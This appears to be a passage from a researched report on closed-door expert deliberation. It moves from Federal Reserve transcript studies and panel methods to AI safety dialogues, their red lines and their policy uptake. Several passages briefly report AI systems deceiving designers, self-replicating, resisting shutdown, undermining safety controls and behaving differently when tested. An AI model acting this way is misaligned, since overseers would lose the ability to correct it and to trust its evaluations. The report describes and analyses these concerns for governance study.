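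The change is a good natural experiment because members neither chose nor expected it. But it tests only a mild form of openness, because no outsider entered the room and publication came five years later, too late to affect the decision members were about to make, though it could still affect their reputations.

### Members objected less often

Meade and Stasavage studied meetings from 1989 to 1997. Greenspan would propose an interest rate and then ask the others for their views, so the researchers could record who objected. After 1993 members were less likely to object, even after allowing for economic conditions and inflation forecasts. The researchers used the formal votes as a check. Votes had always been public, so publishing the transcripts should not have changed them, and in their statistical model it did not.

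The raw counts are harder to interpret. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) used the same data but left out 1993 and counted only voting members.

| | 1989–92 | 1994–97 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions recorded | 325 | 320 |
| Spoke against the chairman's proposal | 48 (15%) | 27 (8%) |
| Voted against it | 35 (11%) | 13 (4%) |

Votes against Chairman Greenspan fell even more steeply than spoken objections. Publication of the transcripts cannot easily explain this, so members were probably also coming to agree with him for other reasons. *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (Gardner and Woolley, 2017) points out that new, more moderate members joined during these years and that Greenspan may have worked harder to win agreement.

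Gardner and Woolley measured reasoning instead of disagreement. They searched every transcript from 1978 to 2007 for words and phrases that people use to give or assess reasons. These terms appeared in 14.3 per cent of sentences before the change and 18.6 per cent after it. But the rise had begun when Greenspan became chairman in 1987, and publication had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for the chairman and other conditions. Their method measures how often members gave reasons but can't establish whether those were their real reasons.

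### Better preparation and more conformity

Hansen and colleagues looked separately at the two main parts of each meeting. In the first, members describe the state of the economy, largely from prepared material. In the second, they respond to the chairman's proposal.

A simple comparison of averages would mix the effect of publication with everything else that changed after 1993. The researchers therefore compared members with one another. A newcomer has more to gain from impressing outsiders than a veteran whose ability is already known, so publication should affect newcomers more. Their equation is

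y = α + δ + ηE + φTE + ε

Here y is a measure of one member's speech at one meeting, such as the number of questions asked. α is the member's usual level, and δ is the effect of anything that affected everyone at that meeting. E is the member's years of experience in the Federal Reserve, T is 0 before November 1993 and 1 from then on, and ε is the variation left over. The important term is φ, which shows whether the effect of experience changed after that date.

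The team applied this to the 19 members serving when the news broke. The table shows how newcomers changed compared with colleagues with 20 more years of experience, as a percentage of the average before the change.

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | Up 48% | Up 78% |
| Separate statements | No significant change | Down 34% |
| Questions asked | No significant change | Down 52% |
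| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not measured | Up 3.5% |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more thoroughly. They cited more data and raised a wider range of topics when discussing the economy. But when discussing the chairman's proposal, they spoke less often, kept to fewer topics and were less inclined to disagree.

To find out which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence by checking whether others went on to discuss the topics that member had raised. They gave more weight to colleagues who were influential themselves. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including over what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting. The researchers concluded that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity.

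The evidence of conformity is weaker than the evidence of preparation. The rise in newcomers' estimated chance of not dissenting was no longer statistically significant when the researchers sorted the transcripts into 70 topics instead of 40, or when they used Meade and Stasavage's record of who objected. The influence measure has a different weakness, since colleagues may pick up a topic because someone raised it confidently, whether or not the point was sound.

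### Did the real argument move elsewhere?

Greenspan also predicted that openness would drive members to settle matters one-to-one before the meeting. In a model by Swank and colleagues, members who want to look competent meet informally, agree on a position and then present it at the recorded meeting. If some members are left out of the informal talks, the group decides with less information than it would in a fully closed meeting.

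Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, described such talks in a memoir that Swank and colleagues quote. Greenspan at first visited the governors one by one. Later he used a board meeting the day before the official meeting, and Meyer called it "a much truer give-and-take" than the official one. The regional presidents did not take part. Consistent with this, spoken objections by governors fell from 17 in 1989–92 to 5 in 1994–97. Figures in Calomiris (2020) imply that governors cast 204 of the 373 dissenting votes between 1957 and 1993, but only 4 of the 76 between 1994 and 2013.

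Meyer joined after the transcripts became public, so he could not say from experience whether private talks had been rarer before. Private talks also cannot explain all the changes in the transcripts, because Hansen and colleagues' main results became stronger when they left out the governors, who had the best chance of talking to Greenspan privately.

### Were the decisions any better?

A committee can disagree less and still make better decisions if the objections no longer raised were poor ones. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) tried to estimate how often members recommended the right policy. They used 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008, and a model of what members knew, what they preferred and what they wanted outsiders to think of them.

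They found that publication reduced disagreement but made correct recommendations more likely overall. It improved recommendations in recessions but worsened them in booms. The overall improvement came mainly because members suppressed their personal leanings towards higher or lower interest rates to look competent and unbiased.

The result depends heavily on the model, because nobody can observe which interest rate would have been correct. The researchers also reduced each decision to a choice between tighter and looser policy. In a laboratory, the experimenter can know the right answer. According to Hansen and colleagues, *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, an experiment by Fehrler and Hughes, found evidence of conformity under openness. But people in such experiments typically get their information from the experimenter, so openness cannot lead them to prepare better.

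Iaryczower and colleagues also found some evidence that people speak more independently in private. The regional presidents answer partly to boards in their own districts. Once their words were going to be published, presidents from areas with high unemployment became more likely to favour lower interest rates. The researchers found no clear link between local unemployment and the presidents' positions while members thought the discussions were secret. A company scientist might likewise defend the firm's position more faithfully on the record, although a central banker's ties to a district are weaker than an employee's ties to a firm.

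However, secrecy did not protect members from one another. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, studied transcripts from 1966 to 1990, when members still believed their discussions were private. UT Austin's plain summary of the research, *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), describes widespread disagreement about how the economy worked, behind a united front that owed much to the chair's power. Members who dissented had less influence on policy at later meetings. The Chatham House Rule would not have helped them, because it hides a speaker's identity only from people outside the room.

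On balance, the Federal Reserve studies suggest that delayed publication made discussion stiffer and less argumentative but did not make the decisions worse. This may not apply to a single meeting on a new technology. Committee members met eight times a year, had staff to help them prepare and could return to a point at the next meeting. Scientists invited for two days have less chance to prepare, and some would not come if they expected a transcript.

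### Facts that only one person knows

Frankness is most valuable when someone in the room knows something the others do not. Psychologists study this situation with hidden-profile experiments, in which they give some facts to every member of a group and each of the other facts to only one member. The group can find the best answer only by pooling their facts.

Suppose four experts are judging whether a laboratory design is safe. All four know the same two reasons to think it safe, and each also knows one reason to think it unsafe that the others don't know. Each expert therefore knows two reasons for approval and one against, and leans towards approval. But together they know two reasons for approval and four against. If the reasons are equally strong, the group should reject the design.

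Groups in these experiments tend to discuss what everyone already knows and miss what only one member knows. In the example, the four experts would find that they all leaned the same way, repeat the two familiar reasons and approve the design. They could do this honestly and without pressure from a chair.

Closing a meeting removes one obstacle to pooling information, because an engineer may reveal a test result that an employer would not want published. But the other members may still not ask for that result or give it enough attention. A chair could help by asking all the members, before anyone states a conclusion, what they know that the others may not.

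### How much evidence do 25 experts provide?

Even when each expert reports honestly, a long list of experts may provide little independent evidence. Experts who trained in the same departments, read the same papers and rely on the same data are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

Statisticians can express this as an effective number of experts. Suppose that n experts each estimate a quantity, such as the probability of an accident. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The variance of the average estimate is then

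σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors were independent, r would be zero and the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal shows how many independent experts would give an equally precise average:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation of errors | 25 experts | 50 experts | Upper limit, however many experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50 | None |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 8.5 | 10 |
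| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, 25 experts are worth about three independent ones, and inviting another 25 from the same field adds almost nothing. Inviting 25 from a second field instead would make the group worth about 6.1 independent experts, if the correlation within each field were 0.3 and errors in different fields were unrelated. The choice of guests may therefore matter more than the number.

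The formula assumes that all the experts are equally accurate, that the errors of every pair have the same correlation, that the group takes a simple average, and that the errors average out to zero. If a whole field underestimates a danger for the same reason, the group's estimate is less accurate than the table suggests. The correlation has to be between errors because experts can also agree because they are all right. Nobody can measure those errors for a disaster that has never happened, so 0.3 is only an illustration.

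Discussion can make each expert more accurate, but it can also raise the correlation between their errors, because people influence one another. If discussion raises the correlation among 25 experts from 0.1 to 0.3, their effective number falls from 7.4 to 3.0. Their average will then be as precise as before only if discussion also reduces the variance of each expert's error by about 59 per cent. This could easily happen if someone reveals a decisive test result, but if members mostly defer to the chair, the group could end up more confident and less accurate.

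### Anonymous rounds

The Delphi method, which some of the medical panels used, is meant to let experts learn from one another without deferring to anyone. Panellists normally do not know who gave which answer, so anonymity protects them from their colleagues as well as from the public.

Delphi panellists also record a first opinion before hearing anyone else's, whereas Greenspan stated his proposal before the others gave their views on it. Those first answers are the most independent evidence the panel will produce. Delphi also keeps panellists from wearing each other down late at night, as could happen when NIH panels drafted their statements.

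The drawback is that panellists cannot easily question one another. If someone gives an unusually high estimate of a risk, the others may never learn that it rests on an unpublished experiment, unless the organisers collect reasons as well as ratings. They also cannot ask whether an anonymous argument comes from someone with money at stake. Conformity can also return in later rounds, as the arthritis study acknowledged.

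RAND's method for medical panels combines the two approaches by having experts rate separately before and after a face-to-face discussion. A group assessing technological risk could do the same and publish both sets of ratings. Readers would then know how much the experts agreed before they influenced one another, and whether the meeting changed many minds.

### Statements that hide disagreement

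Joint statements rarely give readers this information. The philosopher John Beatty argues that such a statement can hide disagreement among the experts who issue it. A group can accept a text as its collective position even if some members do not believe all of it. Those members may go along because they think people will stop trusting experts who argue in public.

The model by Swank and colleagues shows why experts are strongly tempted to hide disagreement. In it, competent members always judge the situation correctly, while the others only guess. Competent members therefore agree with one another, so outsiders treat disagreement as a sign that somebody is incompetent. Members do not know their own ability, and the public never learns which decision was right.

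Suppose that three members should act only if all three privately favour acting, and that the public knows this. Let p be the chance, before the meeting, that any one member is competent. If the committee acts, outsiders infer that all three agreed, and they revise that chance to

p(1 + p)² / (1 + 3p²)

If p is 50 per cent, it rises to about 64 per cent. If the committee does nothing, outsiders suspect that the members may have disagreed, and the chance falls to 46 per cent. When only two of the three favour acting, all three have a reputational reason to act anyway and present the decision as unanimous. Private discussion makes this possible because nobody outside hears the objection. Secrecy can therefore distort both the decision and the public account of it.

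Committees do hide disagreement in practice. In *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) found that 11.8 per cent of voting members' stated views on the interest rate went against Greenspan's proposal, but only 7.5 per cent of official votes did. Swank and colleagues counted 75 spoken objections, 43 of which came from members who then voted for the proposal. Meade suggests that some objections were too small to justify a formal dissent, and that members may have wanted to protect the institution or support the chairman, who had to defend the decision in Congress. She also cites a study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, in which justices dissented in 40 per cent of private conference votes but only 9 per cent of published decisions.

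Some of this is reasonable, because a committee has to set one interest rate, and a member who wanted a slightly different one can honestly support the result. A statement about risk is different, because readers use it to judge how certain the experts are. Nobody reading the mammography panel's unanimous draft, for example, could have told how differently its members would advise women in their forties.

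## What have off-the-record AI safety meetings agreed?

AI researchers have met in private to discuss the dangers of AI since at least 2009. They have agreed fairly easily on what scientists should study. Some groups have also agreed on things that AI systems must never do or be able to do, but these limits have changed from one statement to the next.

### Asilomar and Puerto Rico, 2009 to 2017

In February 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, brought an invited panel of researchers to Asilomar, where the molecular biologists had met in 1975. The discussions were private, but the panel's chairs published a short report later that year. The researchers were generally sceptical that machines would escape human control. They wanted more work on how to understand and check the behaviour of complex systems, and proposed no limits.

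The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, organised the next two meetings. In January 2015 it invited researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico. It barred journalists and did not allow anyone to publish a participant's remarks without permission. The meeting led to an open letter and a list of research priorities.

Two years later the institute took a larger invited group to Asilomar. Participants commented on draft principles beforehand, then discussed them in small groups and answered a survey about them. The institute then published 23 principles. It put videos of many of the talks online, so outsiders could learn much more about this meeting than about the one in Puerto Rico.

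The 2017 principles covered more than research. One called for strict safety and control measures on AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves. But the principles did not specify the measures, so a developer could endorse this principle and keep building such a system.

### Five dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists

The longest series of closed AI meetings is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a Track II dialogue that began in October 2023. Its conveners were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. According to IDAIS, the Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from AI companies.

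These meetings are fully closed. The organisers choose the participants and afterwards publish the statement, the names of the people who signed it and a short summary, but not the discussion.

Sources disagree about where the first meeting in the series took place. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, places it at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI Safety Summit shortly afterwards. The organisers' page places it at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, as does *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), an announcement by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre that helped run the event. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates the meeting to 18–20 October. The organisers released the statement on 31 October, just before the summit.

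On the same day, Fynn Heide, who signed the statement and later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, published advice for people running such events. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) drew on research about earlier meetings and the literature on Track II diplomacy. The later dialogues followed the Pugwash practice of taking the results to officials, but more directly, since the AI scientists often met officials before the event ended.

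In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists discussed the risks on the first day and presented a finished proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. The company heads included Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The proposal must have been either written quickly or largely drafted beforehand.

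The three-day Venice dialogue that September kept the scientists and policy experts apart for longer. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* reports that the scientists spent the first half developing their statement. Policy experts, including former heads of state, joined only for the later part and heard the result. This order made it harder for politicians to influence the draft, but the scientists also settled their main proposals before hearing from people who knew what governments might accept. Former Irish president Mary Robinson, who joined for the later part, is among the signatories.

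The group met again in July 2025 in Shanghai, where the scientists again took their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. In April 2026 they met at the Royal Society in London, where they drafted and signed a statement within three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

### The five red lines

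At Ditchley Park the scientists called for red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that AI must never have or show, but did not say what those lines should be. They said that if a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy.

The Beijing group supplied the list. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories proposed that no AI system should:

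- be able to make copies of itself or improve itself unless people expressly approve and help;
- take actions to unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

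The five lines were much more specific than the 2017 principles. The line on self-improvement, for example, would stop a developer from building a system that could improve itself unaided, however carefully the developer controlled it. Three of the five forbid a capability, whether or not the system ever uses it.

The wording still left a lot of room for dispute, because nobody had decided how much help with a weapon is "substantial", when an increase in power is "undue" or how often a system must mislead people to do so "consistently". The signatories recognised this and wanted researchers to develop ways of testing for the red lines before there was a meaningful risk that a system would cross them. They also said developers would have to show, by experiment, quantitative guarantee or mathematical proof, that their systems would stay within the lines.

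### What later statements kept and changed

The Beijing signatories promised to build on their list of red lines at future dialogues. The statement from the Venice meeting, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), adds no new ones. It refers to "red lines such as those defined in the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement" and concentrates on how to enforce them.

The main addition was an early-warning threshold, a level of capability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. Developers of models above it would have to submit a detailed argument that the system is safe, called a safety case, which independent auditors would check. This made the Beijing demand for proof more practical, because regulators could concentrate on a few powerful models. But the signatories set no thresholds, and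 they wrote that scientists still needed to reach further consensus on the red lines.

The demand for safety funding may have weakened. The 2023 and Beijing statements both called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The archived Venice statement instead proposed international funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. But the version Gardels printed in *Noema*, a magazine connected to the institute that hosted the meeting, keeps the target of a third.

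The versions also define a safety case differently. In the archived text, it must be a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community, while in *Noema* it must show a low probability of harm in a transparent and explainable way. Neither publication explains the differences. If one version was an earlier draft, someone changed the substance of an agreed statement, and outsiders cannot tell who asked for the changes.

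By July 2025 the scientists in Shanghai thought the danger was no longer only in the future. They wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* notes that earlier statements had placed such risks largely in the future, although much of the rest repeated what the group had said before. (Concordia AI is a Beijing-based safety organisation whose head signed the statement.)

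The Shanghai signatories called on the world to establish red lines that inspectors could verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. A similar group had proposed five red lines in Beijing sixteen months earlier, but governments had still not adopted any set of them, so the Shanghai group asked again. The signatories did not announce that AI had crossed the Beijing line on deception, which covers only systems that mislead people consistently.

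The Shanghai red lines also had a different emphasis. Concordia AI calls them "behavioral", and the organisers describe them as covering actions that AI must never take. A model that can copy itself but never does would breach the Beijing rule on copying, but might not breach a rule about behaviour. Companies can accept rules about behaviour more easily, because they can keep a capable model if they can control it. However, such rules are weaker if a model behaves well only during tests.

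The London statement of April 2026 is a bigger departure. It deals mainly with criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it does not use the term "red lines". Loss of control over AI systems, which was central in Shanghai, comes up briefly at the end as a future risk. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text in English and Chinese.

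| Dialogue | Red lines | Checks on developers | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Wanted but not defined; immediate shutdown if crossed | Independent audits; proof to regulators that systems will not cross the lines | At least a third of AI research budgets |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five proposed | Burden of proof on developers | At least a third |
| Venice, September 2024 | Beijing lines cited; early-warning thresholds added | Safety cases, audits and monitoring after release | "A significant fraction" or a third, depending on the version |
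| Shanghai, July 2025 | Verifiable limits on behaviour | Safety tests before release and monitoring afterwards | Investment in systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Term not used; thresholds for cyberattack capabilities | Testing before release, and delay where necessary | Sustained investment, with no share given |

The London signatories wrote that some leading AI systems could already carry out offensive cyber operations that had once taken specialists weeks. They also cited controlled studies in which AI substantially helped people plan virology experiments. In Beijing, the group had wanted to keep AI from acquiring similar abilities. Now it wanted developers to give security experts early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, check users' identities and restrict dangerous biological capabilities to vetted researchers.

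This is a retreat from prohibition to controlled access, although the signatories did not describe it that way. It may have been sensible, because a ban on such models gives a government little guidance once they exist. But the retreat suggests that the agreement lasted mainly as a shared concern, while the limits changed as the technology passed them.

On some points the London text is firmer and easier to test. The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on cyber capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delayed release, and to write them into a "legal compact" instead of relying only on voluntary promises. They also predicted that within a year people with minimal resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states, a prediction outsiders will be able to check by late April 2027.

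### Who signed again?

A later statement is better evidence of lasting agreement if the same people signed it. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements, so readers can count how many people signed more than one.

Of the 24 people who signed the Beijing red lines, 12 also signed in Shanghai. Only six people signed all four statements from 2023 to 2025, and two of them, Heide and Adam Gleave, worked for organisations that ran or supported the dialogues. The others were Bengio, Yao, Russell and the law professor Gillian Hadfield. Ya-Qin Zhang may be a seventh, but the organisers' two published lists differ on whether he signed in Venice. All four conveners signed again in London.

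The continuity is therefore strongest among the series' organisers, so it is weaker evidence of lasting agreement, as with medical panels appointed by the same society. A missing signature does not show that someone changed their mind, since they may not have been invited or able to travel.

Some of the signers worked for companies that would have to obey the limits, though their signatures did not commit those companies to anything. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing but not in Venice or Shanghai. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the American company Anthropic, signed in both Venice and Shanghai.

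### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government asked a much larger group to agree only on research. On 26 April 2025 it held a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Attendance was by invitation, but the organisers published a list of contributors with their affiliations. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, who took part as individuals.

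Before the meeting, a committee of eight experts, including Bengio, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, wrote a draft. It drew on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science that Bengio chaired, and on lists of research priorities by companies and government institutes. All the participants received the draft, and the committee revised it several times after written comments and discussion in person. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), published on 8 May, describes the result as a synthesis of "points of broad consensus".

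This procedure gave participants more time than an NIH panel had, but the report has less information about how far they agreed. It includes no votes or ratings for individual priorities, and the contributors it lists did not necessarily support every recommendation.

The report sorts research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, developing systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after release. It leaves out policy, which let people who disagreed sharply about the danger cooperate. It quotes the safety report's finding on the chance that humans will lose control of AI within several years: "some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur". Both groups could support better methods for measuring the risk.

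### What changed in the 2026 edition

Singapore held a second conference on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, and published a new edition in July. All eight members of the original committee returned, and six people joined them, including Yao and Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. About a third of the people named in the first edition are also named in the second.

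OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all had staff on both lists, but they were different people each time. Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group had people only on the second. The project has kept its leaders and the interest of the large American companies, but its second edition does not show that the company researchers on the first list still held the same views a year later.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the three research areas and adds a fourth, societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and respond to accidents and misuse. In 2025, resilience was a short part of the section on control. It became a separate area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. As in the London statement three months earlier, experts gave more attention to harm they no longer expected to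 prevent entirely.

| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Main areas | Assessment, development, control | The same, plus societal resilience |
| Measurement of risk | Its own section on the science of measurement | No separate section; discussed under evaluations |
| Loss of control | Wide disagreement about its likelihood noted | That passage left out; more on recent experiments |
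| Red lines | Technical red lines listed as future work | Clear and usable red lines still listed as a research priority |
| AI agents, which act with little human supervision | Covered within the general research agenda | A companion report with ten principles |

Many priorities became more specific in 2026. The writers had discussed tests for dangerous capabilities in general terms in 2025, but now they wanted harder tests of cyberattack skills and studies measuring how much AI helps someone trying to make a biological weapon. They put more weight on models that can detect when they are being tested, because test results are unreliable if a model behaves differently during the test. They also gave more attention to models that anyone can download, because the best of these were by then only an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models.

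The removal of the passage on disagreement is harder to interpret. Experts may have moved closer together, or the writers may have stopped reporting the disagreement, and readers cannot tell which without a record of the participants' estimates. Both editions state that current systems are not capable enough to cause a loss of control. The 2026 edition describes new experiments in which AI systems copied themselves or resisted being shut down, but it also calls the assessment of this risk more a matter of prediction than an empirical science.

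The companion report comes closer to rules for conduct. Its ten principles include giving an agent only the access its task requires, keeping records that let people trace what it did, and making sure people can interrupt it. The principles are based partly on what leading developers already do, so they can spread good practice to other firms but may require little new from the companies that supplied the examples. The report also acknowledges that some principles are much better developed than others, and that the safety of groups of interacting agents is still an open research problem.

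### Why research was easier to agree on than limits

The Singapore Consensus looks for areas of "mutual interest", where rivals can cooperate without giving up much. It compares AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information. The 2026 edition says that agreeing on research and sharing the results "serves every party at little to no competitive cost".

That helps explain why more than 100 people from competing companies and countries could contribute to the same document. It also makes their agreement a weaker guide to what they would do under pressure. A company can support research on detecting a dangerous capability and still release a model that has it. A red line would require the company to hold the model back, perhaps while a competitor released one.

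In Beijing, red lines were prohibitions, while both Singapore editions treat them as something researchers still need to define. The two positions are compatible, since nobody can enforce a limit without a way to tell when a system has crossed it. But endorsing the research does not commit a person to the prohibitions, even if the documents use the same phrase.

Agreement on research is still useful when ignorance is the main obstacle. The 2026 paper questions whether ignorance is always the main obstacle. It notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them.

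### Meetings without a joint commitment

Some recent meetings have produced no agreement, or only principles that the participants did not formally adopt. In April 2026 more than 100 experts from universities, governments, campaign groups and AI companies met at Asilomar to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles, which are separate from the 23 Asilomar principles of 2017. One is that AI must not start, authorise or otherwise cause the use of nuclear weapons.

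The conference secretariat stated that it had adopted these principles "on the basis of deliberations" among the experts. The secretariat could write a firm rule without finding wording that everyone in the room would accept, but its statement does not show how many of them supported the rule. The organisers called the statement the first in a continuing process and expected to revise it.

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, held discussions in Athens in 2025 under the Chatham House Rule, so outsiders could not tell whether a company had supported a limit on its own products.

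In Scotland in September 2026, King Charles met the leaders of AI companies. These leaders could have changed their companies' plans themselves, unlike most of the scientists who had signed the red lines. The meeting ended without any commitments.

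## Have the AI statements changed what companies and governments do?

The scientists who met in private asked companies and governments for specific measures, some of which later appeared in laws, company policies and diplomatic texts. This is weak evidence that the scientists influenced them, because campaigners, officials and the companies themselves were proposing similar measures. A link between a statement and later conduct is documented if the people who acted cited the statement or left records of using it. It is plausible if there was a known way for the statement to reach them and the timing fits. It is unsupported if the only connection is a similar idea. By this standard, nearly all the documented effects of the AI statements are on other statements.

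### Did governments use the scientists' texts?

In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the conveners of the IDAIS dialogues, described their statements as a "critical and credible source of references" for many governments' policies and regulations, including China's. He was well placed to know, because the group had presented its Beijing proposal to senior Chinese officials. But he named no policy, and like the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, he had a reason to overstate the influence of a series he helped to run. His claim is plausible, and a regulation that cited a statement or an official draft that borrowed its wording would document it.

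The governments that signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety of 9 November 2026, named the efforts that they thought had prepared the way for it. The text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists two G7 initiatives, company promises made in Seoul in 2024, a UN Security Council meeting and an appeal by national leaders in September, but does not mention any of the scientists' dialogues. Diplomats tend to credit governments' own events, so the omission is only weak evidence against Zhang's view.

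The dialogues are easier to connect to campaigners than to companies or governments. All four IDAIS conveners signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal of September 2025. Its organisers support their case by pointing out that leading American and Chinese scientists had already asked for specific red lines. A year later, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) cited the Global Call. These links don't count as uptake, because the scientists were asking developers and governments to act.

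### The red line on self-improvement

The Beijing red line of March 2024 allowed AI to improve itself only with people's explicit approval and help. By September 2026 many people were arguing about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then does the same. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin attributes the alarm to a series of incidents and new warnings from researchers. The heads of rival companies also called for restraint. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in an essay published on 12 September.

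Developers did not adopt the Beijing line, which would have given them a common rule about when to stop. Two and a half years after the Beijing scientists proposed it, three non-profits were still asking for a shared limit. AI Safety Connect, which organises meetings on AI governance, published a statement on 24 September with CeSIA of France and The Future Society. They wrote that companies recognised the danger but still "set, measure, and judge their own limits". They wanted governments to use those limits to establish one common threshold that independent bodies could verify, and to limit self-improvement until it could be done safely.

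The organisers had access to powerful people. AI Safety Connect invited about 300 heads of state, ministers, diplomats, executives and researchers to an invitation-only meeting at UN headquarters that month (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, 2026). But other campaigners were still demanding action afterwards. Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) called for immediate limits on the use of self-improvement. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026)Accused the company by name. This shows that the critics saw no effective limit, but it does not establish how far Anthropic had automated its research.

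The Beijing wording would have been hard to enforce anyway. Suppose a company's researchers approve every project, but AI agents do most of the work of designing the next model. The company could say that it had not crossed the line because people had approved and helped, yet the models might improve faster than anyone could check them. AI Safety Connect's version avoids this problem but creates another by leaving "safely" undefined.

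No evidence connects the limits that companies set for themselves with the Beijing statement. A surge in public attention is a more immediate explanation for the executives' calls for restraint. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that this surge came after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced on 9 September that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Martin also doubts that a slowdown will follow, because the companies' competing incentives work against it.

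### An appeal with a deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is easier to judge than most statements because it includes a deadline. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Its announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), came out on 22 September, during the UN General Assembly. More than 200 people had signed by then, including ten Nobel laureates, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. The number of signatories later passed 300.

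The Global Call for AI Red Lines gave examples of red lines but did not endorse any, and its organisers left the choice to scientists and diplomats. They called red lines the "lowest common denominator" on which states could agree. Critics of medical panels have used almost the same phrase as a complaint, but the appeal presents it as an advantage, since even rival states want to avoid a disaster that would cross their borders.

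Governments had already agreed to some of the appeal's examples, so those agreements cannot count as results of it. The organisers note that the United States and China had accepted that AI should not control nuclear launches, and that all 193 members of UNESCO had adopted a ban on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance.

By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the signatories wanted. They came closest with two voluntary texts. On 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued the first, published in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). AI Safety Connect counted more than 27 heads of state and government by the end of that week. The second, the Paris Call, followed in November. The table compares both texts with what the scientists requested at the IDAIS dialogues.

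| What the scientists wanted | Leaders' call, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines | None; mentions unspecified "capability thresholds" | None |
| Proof of safety before release | Mandatory testing before release | A common framework for evaluation, still to be written |
| Independent audits | Independent evaluators with enough access to assess risks | Developers to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
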